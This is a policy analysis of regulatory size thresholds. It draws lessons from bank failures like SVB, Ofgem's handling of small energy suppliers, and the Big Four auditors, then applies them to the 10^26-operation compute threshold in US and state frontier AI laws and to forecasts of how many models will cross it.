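The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of size thresholds, blames the March 2023 failures of SVB, Signature Bank and Silvergate Bank on concentrated deposits, weak liquidity and poor risk management. It says all three banks fell well short of the thresholds, but for SVB that is true only of the highest ones. SVB had more than twice the $100 billion in assets that put it in category IV, so it was a lightly regulated member of the large-bank group.

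SVB is a weak example of displacement, in which attention to designated firms leaves less for other firms, because its supervisors paid enough attention to find 31 problems. Some evidence suggests that supervision concentrated on larger banks after the financial crisis. Alvero and colleagues cite research showing that regulators spent considerably more hours on banks above $10 billion, although this alone doesn't show that smaller banks received less attention.

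On 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation invoked a legal exception for systemic risk and protected all of SVB's depositors, though not its shareholders. About nine-tenths of the bank's deposits had been above the insurance limit of $250,000. SVB had never been on the global list, and the 2019 rules had placed it in the least demanding category for large banks, yet officials treated its failure as a threat to the whole system. They feared that depositors would run from other banks with similar weaknesses, a danger that would not show up in a formula that scores each bank by its own size.

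### What carries over to compute

The bank evidence gives good reason to expect some AI developers to stay just below a compute threshold if crossing it is costly, and suggests that the cost need not be large. How far developers would go is harder to predict, because a bank earns income on its assets, whereas a developer would prefer to get the same model with less compute.

Detecting avoidance would be much harder among AI developers than among banks. Banks file balance sheets every quarter on standard forms, and auditors and examiners check their books. Developers mostly report their own training compute, and the European Commission allows them a 30% margin of error. Errors that large could hide bunching as narrow as the banks'. There are also few frontier developers. Even with good data, Liberty Street Economics could find no systematic evidence of bunching at $50 billion because only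 a handful of banks were near that line.

A bank can window-dress its year-end accounts by selling assets in December and buying them back in January, but a developer cannot undo a training run to get back under a compute threshold. Company tests are a closer parallel. For example, a company near the $500 million annual revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois could delay some sales until the next year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be harder to manipulate this way because it adds up revenue and spending over 36 months, which smooths out short-term changes.

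Slow phase-in is a bigger danger for AI than it was for banking. SVB tripled in size in two years, while its new obligations were phased in over three. A developer can train, release and replace a model in less time than that. A transition period based on a company's size could therefore end after the model that made the company dangerous is in wide use.

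## What did the labels Big Four and Big Six do in British audit and energy?

Journalists, politicians and regulators used "Big Six" for the energy suppliers and "Big Four" for the auditors that dominated their markets, but no British law defines either term. A bank on the global list has to hold extra capital, whereas a company had no extra duties just because it was called one of the Big Six or Big Four. The two markets therefore help show whether a name without legal force can affect which companies receive scrutiny.

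### An inquiry into six suppliers

The Big Six were British Gas, EDF Energy, E.ON, npower, Scottish Power and SSE, all of which grew out of the old gas and electricity monopolies. In June 2014 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to investigate the market, after household bills had risen much faster than inflation for years.

The CMA's *Energy market investigation* (2016) called the Big Six the "Six Large Energy Firms" and gathered much of its evidence from them. It examined their accounts for 2009 to 2014, the prices their customers paid and the complaints they received. About 70% of their customers were on the standard variable tariff, the default for households that never choose another, and most of their customers could have saved a considerable amount by switching. The CMA estimated that weak competition cost households about £1.4 billion a year.

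It made sense to concentrate on these companies because they supplied just under 90% of British households, but this did not necessarily mean treating them harshly. The CMA rejected the popular complaint that they used their power stations to squeeze out rivals that only sold energy, and it found no sign of excessive profits from generation. Amountzias, Dagdeviren and Patokos (2017) even argue in *A Waste of Energy?* that the outcome favoured the large companies.

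The inquiry mainly examined whether households paid too much. It was not designed to find out which suppliers would survive a sudden rise in wholesale prices, and the suppliers most at risk were not among the Big Six.

### Easier rules for small rivals

The UK government already exempted small suppliers from several of the social and environmental schemes it required energy companies to run, such as insulating homes or taking money off poorer households' bills. Each scheme needed new systems that cost a small supplier much more per customer than a large one, so the government considered the schemes a barrier to entry. The exemptions covered suppliers with fewer than 50,000 customers, and the government then proposed raising that threshold to 100,000.

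Ministers eventually set the threshold at 250,000 customers for two of the schemes. In The Engineer's *Smaller energy suppliers to benefit from cut in red tape*, the energy minister, Charles Hendry, justified the change by pointing out that six big companies supplied more than 99% of people. The government later reversed course, lowering the threshold for its main energy-efficiency scheme and the Warm Home Discount to 200,000 customers in April 2019 and 150,000 a year later, according to Ofgem's *Supplier threshold guidance* (2019). Citizens Advice welcomed the first cut in *Requiring smaller energy suppliers to provide the Warm Home Discount*, because larger suppliers' customers had been paying for policies that benefited everyone.

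These exemptions lowered small suppliers' costs but did not relax any test of financial strength, because Ofgem had no minimum capital requirement for suppliers of any size. It had also largely stopped asking applicants for business plans and financial statements in 2003, and it let intermediaries obtain licences to sell or rent to newcomers. The economics consultancy Oxera's *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022), which Ofgem commissioned, describes the result as a "free bet", in which a new supplier's owners could take large risks with little of their own money, keep any profits and walk away from any losses.

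In a hypothetical example, a supplier has 200,000 customers who pay by monthly direct debit and are each £100 in credit at the end of the summer. That gives it £20 million to spend without raising anything from investors. It hasn't bought its winter energy in advance, and wholesale prices rise until each customer costs £150 more to supply than they pay. The supplier loses £30 million and fails. Another supplier takes over its customers and honours their credit, and a levy on every household's bill covers the cost.

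Oxera found that many of the suppliers that later failed had used customers' credit in this way, and that some had entered the market when wholesale prices were low and undercut rivals that had bought energy in advance. Ofgem knew by 2018 that suppliers were using customers' credit like this. In October 2019 it proposed that suppliers protect at least half of that credit, but it then slowed the plan, partly because insurance would cost small suppliers more and might discourage entry. No such protection was in force when prices rose in 2021.

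The following timeline, based on Oxera's account, compares the growth of the smaller suppliers with Ofgem's response.

| Period | The market | Ofgem's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27 household suppliers; the Big Six have over 90% of customers | Few financial checks on entry or afterwards |
| 2016–17 | The Big Six's share falls below 80% during 2017 | Review of licensing delayed |
| 2018 | 73 suppliers; those outside the Big Six have more than 24% | Consultation on stricter licensing begins |
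| 2019 | Few new suppliers enter after June | Stricter checks for new applicants from June |
| 2020 | More than 60 suppliers already in the market | First broad request for data on suppliers' finances |
| 2021 | Wholesale prices soar and failures multiply | A general duty of financial responsibility from January; analysis of the new data supports monitoring from September |

In 2014 Ofgem could reasonably have thought that the failure of a small supplier would do little harm. By 2018 almost a quarter of the market depended on suppliers whose finances Ofgem hardly monitored. Ofgem took three more years to introduce rules for existing suppliers.

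### Nearly thirty failures

The wholesale price of gas rose nearly sixfold between February and December 2021. Since 2019 a price cap had limited what suppliers could charge households on default tariffs, and Ofgem updated it only every six months. A supplier that had not bought enough energy in advance had to buy it at the new price while the cap was still based on the old one.

According to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market*, 28 suppliers failed in the year after June 2021, not counting Bulb, the largest to fail. Ofgem moved their nearly 2.4 million customers to other companies without interrupting supply. The audit office, which examines public spending for Parliament, put the cost at £2.7 billion, or about £94 for each energy customer in the country, and customers of suppliers that had stayed solvent had to pay too.

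The 28 suppliers had an average of about 85,000 customers each. Ofgem had expected any failures to involve suppliers with few customers, and it was mostly right about their size, but it wrongly treated the risks as separate. Many suppliers had made the same bet on wholesale prices, so the same shock ruined them together. A size threshold would not have identified this risk, because the failure of any one of these companies would have done little harm.

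Bulb entered the market in September 2015 and had about 1.6 million customers when it collapsed in November 2021, too many to transfer to another supplier in the usual way. The government paid an administrator to keep it running, at a cost of £0.9 billion in the first financial year alone. Octopus Energy, which had also started in 2015, then bought the business.

Bulb was well above every exemption threshold, so the exemptions cannot explain why it failed. But it does show the weakness of a label based on an industry's history, because in six years it became important enough to need a government rescue without ever joining the Big Six. An AI developer could likewise become important without being on a familiar list of leading laboratories.

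The final cost of the rescue was much lower than forecast. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* reports that the government's forecaster expected a gross cost of £6.5 billion in November 2022, but the administrators later put it at £3.02 billion, mainly because wholesale prices had fallen. Octopus eventually repaid nearly £3 billion, which left the government only about £6 million short, according to The Independent's *Octopus Energy to repay £3bn of taxpayer money used for Bulb takeover*. The bill could have been billions of pounds higher if wholesale prices had kept rising.

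### Prices or poor scrutiny?

The rise in wholesale prices is a large part of why the suppliers failed. Few suppliers failed before 2018, and electricity and gas prices had been fairly stable for a decade. When prices rose, the price cap that Parliament had ordered stopped suppliers from passing on their costs. Ofgem could have inspected small suppliers much more closely and still seen some of them fail.

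Oxera's breakdown of the cost also supports this explanation. By December 2021 Ofgem had approved £1.8 billion in claims from the companies that took over failed suppliers' customers. About 93% of that covered the gap between the wholesale price and the price cap. Much of this gap would have existed even if no supplier had failed, because somebody had to buy expensive energy for those households. Oxera considers the other claims, about £120 million, avoidable. It thinks Ofgem could also have avoided some of the wholesale costs, but does not estimate how much.

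But rising prices do not explain which suppliers failed, because all of them faced the same market and none of the original Big Six went bust. Oxera found that many of the failed companies in its sample owed more than they owned and had not bought enough energy in advance. The National Audit Office agreed that wholesale prices caused the failures, but also concluded that Ofgem's "low bar" for licences had increased the risk and the cost of those failures.

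Attention to the Big Six may partly explain that low bar. Oxera lists their dominance as one of three features of the market that shaped Ofgem's policy, alongside the small number of earlier failures and the long period of stable prices. The CMA's estimate of £1.4 billion in overpayments also strengthened the case for encouraging competition. The displacement test asks whether attention moves away from companies outside a category. Here the evidence is that Ofgem was reluctant to burden small suppliers because it wanted them to compete with the Big Six, not because its inspectors were all busy with the Big Six.

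Households also gained from that policy, because new suppliers offered cheaper deals for several years. Stricter capital rules would probably have raised prices and kept some of those suppliers out. But Citizens Advice's *Market Meltdown* blames Ofgem for failing to act when it knew about widespread problems. That criticism is strongest for the years after 2017, when small suppliers no longer had a small share of the market.

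### The Big Six after there were six

People kept using the name "Big Six" after the original group had changed. In 2018 the CMA's *Summary of provisional findings* on a proposed merger between SSE's household business and npower still divided 72 suppliers into the Six Large Energy Firms and 66 others. That merger fell through. OVO, one of the newer suppliers, bought SSE's household business instead, after the CMA's *OVO / SSE Retail merger inquiry* (2019) cleared the deal in December 2019. E.ON absorbed npower, yet Oxera's review still reported a combined market share of around 60% for the "big six" in December 2021.

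By October 2024 the largest supplier was Octopus, which was not one of the Big Six. Buckley reported in *Octopus Energy becomes GB's largest household supplier* that it had 23.7% of household gas and electricity accounts, narrowly ahead of the next company. Before E.ON bought OVO in October 2026, six companies again held more than 90% of the market, but Octopus and OVO had replaced SSE and npower among them.

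The E.ON deal left three companies with almost three-quarters of the market: Octopus with 26%, E.ON with 25% and British Gas with 23%. Young (2026), in *E.ON Next completes Ovo Energy takeover to create 'big three'*, quotes a consultant who already calls them the "big three". Their combined share is larger than that of the three largest companies in early 2016, when British Gas, SSE and E.ON supplied about 60% of gas customers and 53% of electricity customers. A decade of policy against the Big Six made room for Octopus to become the largest supplier but did not make the market less concentrated.

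On the persistence test, the Big Six label lasted a few years too long, but not long enough to do much damage by itself. There is little sign of feedback, where the label helps companies keep qualifying for it. The Big Six lost about a third of their combined market share between 2015 and 2021, and the exemptions for small suppliers helped their rivals.

Strict rules for everyone can entrench large companies more effectively than a label that applies only to them. After the supplier failures, Ofgem tightened its financial rules, which favoured companies big enough to bear the cost. Cornwall Insight's *E.ON OVO acquisition would see five firms supplying 90% of GB homes* lists regulation, along with high wholesale prices, among the reasons small suppliers left. OVO was one of the largest suppliers, but it made a loss in 2024 and struggled to meet some of the new rules, according to Which?'s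 *Ovo to be bought by E.On*.

Ofgem is now trying to help small suppliers again. Its *Universal Service Threshold Exemption Policy* (2026) proposes to exempt suppliers with fewer than 50,000 household customers from having to offer energy to everyone. The aim is to let them specialise and to increase competition. This exemption is much safer than the old approach to licensing, as long as the financial rules still apply.

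### Why the Big Four are still four

The Big Four auditors are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. A 2019 CMA study found that they audited 97% of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock market. Unlike the energy label, this one has changed with the number of firms. It was the Big Eight in the 1980s, before mergers reduced the number to five. It became the Big Four in 2002 after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron.

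The Big Four therefore give no evidence of a label outlasting the facts, but audit offers better evidence of feedback than energy does. Some banks used to require borrowers, in their loan agreements, to have a Big Four auditor. This could prevent a company that needed a loan from hiring a smaller firm, however good. The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, decided in 2013 to ban these clauses. No regulator had ever certified the four firms as better than other firms, but the clauses had given an informal name something like the official status that protected American credit rating agencies.

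The ban did not change the market much. In March 2018 Grant Thornton, one of the largest firms outside the Big Four, announced that it would stop bidding for FTSE 350 audits because it rarely won them. The label was only one of its difficulties. A multinational company needs an auditor with experienced staff in dozens of countries, and directors who choose a well-known firm are less likely to face criticism if something goes wrong.

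### Reforms that never became law

The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts. The failure set off a series of reviews. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* counts four major ones in 2018 and 2019. Three of them show how differently people understood the problem:

- Sir John Kingman examined the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), found it unfit for purpose and recommended replacing it with a stronger body.
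- The CMA examined competition. It wanted the Big Four to run their audit and consulting businesses separately, and most FTSE 350 companies to hire two auditors, at least one of them from outside the four.
- Sir Donald Brydon examined what an audit is for, and proposed a separate profession of corporate auditors with a clearer duty to look for fraud.

Only the CMA's review was chiefly about the dominance of the four firms. It proposed joint audits, in which both auditors would have been responsible for the whole result. In 2021 the government proposed a weaker version, "managed shared audit", in which a smaller firm would do part of the work and the Big Four firm would remain in charge. AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* says this idea had faded from discussion long before 2026.

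ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) reported that the government also abandoned its wider audit reform bill on 20 January 2026 because the changes would cost large companies too much. Mondaq's *Audit reform government abandons plans to consult on reforms* adds that ministers cited a lack of parliamentary time and the progress made since 2018. They still intend to give the FRC proper legal powers, but have not set a date.

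The bill would also have changed which companies' audits get the closest scrutiny. The strictest rules apply to "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. BHS, a department store chain that collapsed in 2016, was privately owned, so it fell outside this category. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Regulation Regression*, explains that the bill would have added some large private companies. The version the government announced in 2022 would have covered those with at least 750 employees and £750 million in annual turnover. Dropping the bill left that gap open, and the gap is unrelated to the number of audit firms in the Big Four.

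One reform aimed at the four firms did happen without a new law. The FRC asked them, but not smaller firms, to separate their audit practices from the rest of their businesses by mid-2024, and they agreed. An informal label can therefore lead to formal differences in treatment, although here the risk was also greatest at the four firms, because they had by far the largest consulting businesses.

### What inspectors found at smaller auditors

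The FRC inspects a sample of audits each year and judges how much improvement each one needs. In its July 2024 results, at least three-quarters of the inspected audits at each of the Big Four were good or needed only limited improvement. The figures for the next two firms, BDO and Forvis Mazars, were 38% and 44%.

The gap is large, but the samples are small, so two or three bad audits can change a smaller firm's score a lot. The FRC also chooses some audits because they look risky, and smaller firms may have had harder cases because they had taken on some clients that the Big Four no longer wanted. The Big Four have not always done well either. In 2018 the FRC found that half of the FTSE 350 audits it inspected at KPMG needed more than limited improvement.

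ICAEW (2026), the accountants' professional body, claims that audit quality has vastly improved since 2018. The inspection results support this for KPMG but not for BDO or Forvis Mazars. Years of pressure on the Big Four could explain this pattern, if it made them better while other firms got less attention. The four firms having more money to spend on training and internal checks could also explain it. The scores can't separate these explanations because they don't show whether the FRC inspected smaller firms less than it would have without the focus on the Big Four.

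The best-known audit failure by a smaller firm is Grant Thornton's audit of Patisserie Valerie, a chain of cafés. In 2018 the company reported £28.8 million in cash, but that October it turned out to owe almost £10 million. It went into administration in January 2019, and investigators later found that its accounts were wrong by £94 million. The FRC fined Grant Thornton £2.3 million in 2021 for its audits of the three years to 2017, in which it missed warning signs about the company's revenue and cash.

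This is weak evidence that the label diverted the regulator's attention. The FRC already inspected Grant Thornton every year, as it did the Big Four, and annual inspections of KPMG had not prevented the failures at Carillion. An inspector who samples a few of a firm's audits can easily miss a deficient one.

Patisserie Valerie and the inspection results raise a problem for the CMA's main remedy, joint audits, which would have given more large clients to firms whose recent work was often worse than the Big Four's. Ofgem had taken a similar risk when it encouraged small energy suppliers to grow. But the CMA's plan included a safeguard that Ofgem's lacked: in most cases, a Big Four firm would have checked the same accounts and shared responsibility for any mistakes.

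## How did 10^26 operations become the standard line for frontier AI?

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and two of the 2026 federal proposals use the same figure. The threshold entered American regulation in October 2023 as a stopgap in an executive order that is no longer in force. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the threshold. Its history helps explain why legislators kept using it and why it is harder to change now than at the start.

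### A temporary figure

Anderljung and colleagues had already used 10^26 as their example of a compute threshold in July 2023, three months before the order. They also suggested it as an exemption that would spare universities and small developers, since anyone who used less compute would know for certain that the rules did not apply. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone, so only rich developers would cross the line. They suggested that a formula could lower the figure as new models did better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts many dollar amounts for inflation.

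It is unclear whether the White House took the figure from them. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, mentions that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among those who recommended it.

*EO 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". The order described these models mainly by what they could do, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Commerce had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it defined them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's section on reporting gives no reason for either figure.

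The same section covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A cluster at its threshold could therefore train a model at its threshold in a practical amount of time, whether or not the thresholds were chosen for that reason.

No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Within days, CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, warned that rules based on specific technical thresholds could become outdated.

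Commerce surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept 10^26 but moved the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey and tripled the networking speed at which a cluster would count. Commerce explained 10^26 mostly in terms of who would have to report. It said the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. These facts show that the rule would not burden small businesses, but they don't show that danger begins at 10^26.

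Commerce also expected more companies to cross the threshold, and said that its updates might limit how many did. That implies raising the threshold, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering it. There are reasons for both, because growing budgets push harmless models above a fixed threshold while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below it. A regulator with full power to update the threshold would still have had to decide which problem was worse.

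President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while Commerce's rule was still a proposal. The following month xAI released Grok 3, which Maldonado identifies as the first model to pass 10^26 operations.

### From "or" to "and" in SB 1047

The figure had reached California by then. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced models, in February 2024. LawAI compares two versions of its definition. Under the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, the bill covered a model if either of these was true:

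- its training took more than 10^26 operations; or
- its training took enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26.

The comparison with 2024 models would have let the bill cover more efficient models without an amendment. But critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly replaced the comparison with a cost test. It also changed "or" to "and", so the bill covered a new model only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. LawAI points out that the bill went from guarding against covering too few models in the May version to guarding against covering too many in the final version.

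The cost test initially made little difference. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the price of a training run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed that each chip could perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second and would achieve 40% of that:

2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and other problems, which gave $104 million. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, roughly the cost of reaching the EU's threshold.

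The cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. On Clark's assumptions, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations if nothing goes wrong. If the price of a chip-hour halved, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26, and a developer could train a model well past 10^26 operations without being covered. The final bill let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but only a new statute could change the $100 million. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to models costing less than that by lowering the compute figure.

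Wiener gave a more specific reason for 10^26 than Commerce did. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. In a letter to the firm, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, Wiener replied that the threshold excluded many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm". He said existing public models had already been tested for highly hazardous capabilities and were all below the threshold.

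That was a reasonable argument for exempting the models of 2024, but it doesn't show that a model trained with the same compute in 2026 is safe. The May version's comparison with 2024 models would have dealt with this problem. Other critics objected to using compute as a proxy for risk at all. The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote that there was no clear scientific support for it. According to ABC News, both Wiener and Biden's order treated the figure as temporary.

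Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any law to keep pace with the technology. The law he signed a year later used the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How California gave up the power to adjust it

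Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first included a way to change the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis, describes a draft that let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and review the definition every year. The Attorney General had to make the new definition simple, easy for outsiders to verify and, if possible, clear to a developer before training began, and had to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

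Even under the more flexible draft, the Attorney General could not use this power to cover poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, without a new law. If the Attorney General found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required a report to the Legislature with a proposal for dealing with them.

The July draft did cover small models from large developers. It used the 10^26 line to determine which developers it covered, and its duties applied to those developers' foundation models in general. A developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but had to explain how it decided that the model posed no material catastrophic risk. Under such a rule, a company that had trained one model above the line would also have had to publish a report on a small but capable model like o1-mini.

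Legislators had removed both features by September. In a new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that they narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold and took away the Attorney General's power over the definition. In the same round of changes, they dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

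In place of the Attorney General's power, the law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department can suggest criteria other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities. This remit is broader than the state agency's under SB 1047, which would have covered only the compute figures. But the Legislature would have to pass another law to change the definitions.

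| Version | Test for a new model or its developer | How the test could change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Commerce had to update it regularly |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10^26, or expected performance equal to a 2024 model above 10^26 | The performance comparison would cover more efficient models automatically |
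| SB 1047, final version | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | A state agency could reset the compute figure from 2027 |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | A developer with at least one model over 10^26 | The Attorney General could redefine the category from 2027 |
| SB 53, as enacted | Over 10^26, with a higher tier by revenue | The Legislature can pass a new law after yearly advice |

The legislators knew that the figure might go out of date. The committee wrote in its September analysis that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall, and that compute may not remain the best proxy for risk. The governor's working group had advised them to include mechanisms for changing both the numbers and the measures. The department's yearly recommendation to the Legislature is a weak version of such a mechanism. The Reason Foundation, which otherwise likes the law, doubts that the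 department will be able to convince the Legislature.

### New York adopts California's wording

New York's RAISE Act originally defined frontier models differently, requiring that a model exceed 10^26 operations and cost about $100 million to train, much like the final version of SB 1047. The act also covered smaller models distilled from frontier models if they cost at least $5 million to build. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, written soon after Newsom signed that law, said a central question was whether New York would move closer to SB 53.

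The amendments of March 2026 removed both the cost test and the coverage of distilled models. Removing the cost test widened the act's coverage to include a developer that passes 10^26 operations for $69 million, the cost in Clark's example before his allowance for problems. Removing the distillation clause narrowed the coverage, and this change matters more because the clause could have covered capable models trained with little compute.

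Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act draft later used 10^26 too, it seems mainly because California had.

### Entrenchment or useful coordination?

The 10^26 threshold may persist because other rules already use it. The July draft of SB 53 directed the Attorney General to look at thresholds elsewhere, and the final law requires the Department of Technology to consider other jurisdictions' standards. If California, New York and Illinois all look to one another's rules, each can cite the others as a reason to keep the figure. ABC News and the committee's September analysis both mistakenly describe the figure as operations per second, when it is a total number of operations.

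Pierson's account of path dependence also requires that change has become harder over time, and the 10^26 figure meets that requirement. In 2024 the Commerce Department could have replaced it with a single regulation. Changing it in all three states now would take three new laws, and a state that acted alone would no longer have the same threshold as the other two.

On the coordination reading, that match is a benefit. The Reason Foundation warns that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would find the rules much harder to understand and follow. Under New York's original act, a developer already counting operations for California would also have had to estimate the cost of its training run and keep track of distilled models. Senator Scott Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI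 Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The lawmakers behind the three state laws also work together and have made a joint appeal to AI companies (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI*).

A shared definition saves developers some work, but they still face different deadlines, penalties and audit rules because the states copied California's definition without copying all of its duties. States could also get the benefits of coordination from a shared threshold other than 10^26 operations, and they could revise it together.

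If the 10^26 threshold stays fixed, it could miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. The Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold, to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in October 2023.

Some rules and drafts have departed from the figure, which counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment reading:

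- Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.
- Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber capabilities, as CNAS (2026) describes, even though 10^26 was available from the order he had repealed.
- The lower figure for biological models, 10^23, disappeared. SB 53 has no equivalent, and it covers only models trained on a broad data set, so a model trained only on DNA would fall outside it however much compute it used.

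Legislators have therefore been able to choose other tests, and they did not copy everything in Biden's order. But the Michigan bill is not law, and New York dropped its own definition within months. The state laws in force have tended strongly towards 10^26.

Lobbying explains the loss of flexibility better than either reading does. The California Assembly removed the comparison with 2024 models after complaints about innovation, and it removed the Attorney General's power in response to opponents' concerns. Both changes came before New York or Illinois had adopted California's definition, so California cannot have made them to match those states. A company that wants light regulation has good reason to prefer a high, fixed number to one that an official can lower. Coordination then gave other states a reason to copy the definition, but by then most of the ways to revise it were gone.

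The Department of Technology's first report could help show whether the shared threshold reflects coordination or entrenchment. If the report recommends a different threshold, California adopts it, and New York and Illinois soon follow, the shared definition is working as coordination should. If California's legislators instead reject a well-supported change because the other states still use 10^26, that would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment than the copying so far.

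## Which models and developers will a fixed compute line catch or miss?

If legislators leave the threshold at 10^26 operations, it will become too broad as training budgets grow, and too narrow as better algorithms let more capable models stay below it.

### How many models will cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various amounts of compute. They start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assume developers will use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

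They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each size range received about ten times as much compute as the range ten times smaller. A program draws models at random within each range until their compute adds up to that range's share. It repeats the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions, which gives a median and a 90% interval.

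| Released by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far is steadier. The median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, which is within the range of 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues suggested regulators should aim for. The table shows running totals, so its figures are not directly comparable with these yearly ones, but the yearly number of new models above 10^26 also rises, from 7 in 2025 to about 34 in 2028.

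The stability of the relative count comes mostly from the method. Suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP in a year on models they release, and the largest model takes 15% of it. If models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the total and average 6 × 10^26 each, the number of such models is

(0.9 × 10^28) ÷ (6 × 10^26) = 15

If all the compute figures in this example grow fivefold the next year, the count is still 15. If the largest model instead used 30% of the total, the count would be about half that. The forecast is stable because it assumes that compute will stay about as concentrated as it has been. The actual count varied from 7 to 19 between 2020 and 2023.

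Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, made a similar forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030 it expected 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

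Outsiders cannot easily check either forecast, because many companies do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out, but its list stops in mid-2025. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", and it inferred some of the others from test scores, a method that is typically wrong by a factor of about two. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either the largest runs have stopped growing as fast as the forecasts assumed, or companies have stopped revealing enough to estimate them.

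A regulator would also have to deal with far fewer companies than models. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. Duties that apply once per company, such as publishing a safety framework, would therefore grow much more slowly than duties that apply to each model.

A rising count of models above a fixed line means that the category is over-inclusive only if being far behind the frontier makes a model safe. In the median forecast, about two-thirds of the models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 will be below 10^27, while a few of the largest exceed 10^28. The smaller ones will be far from the frontier, but better methods should make many of them more capable than a model trained with the same compute today. If today's models above 10^26 are dangerous enough to regulate, those will be too, unless society has become better at defending itself. The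 growth is still a problem for a regulator with a fixed staff.

### How fast the threshold loses its grip

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If that amount halves at regular intervals, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

halving time × log2(10) ≈ 3.32 × halving time

If the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation estimates, what once took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after about 53 months. If it halves every eight months, the same drop takes about 27 months.

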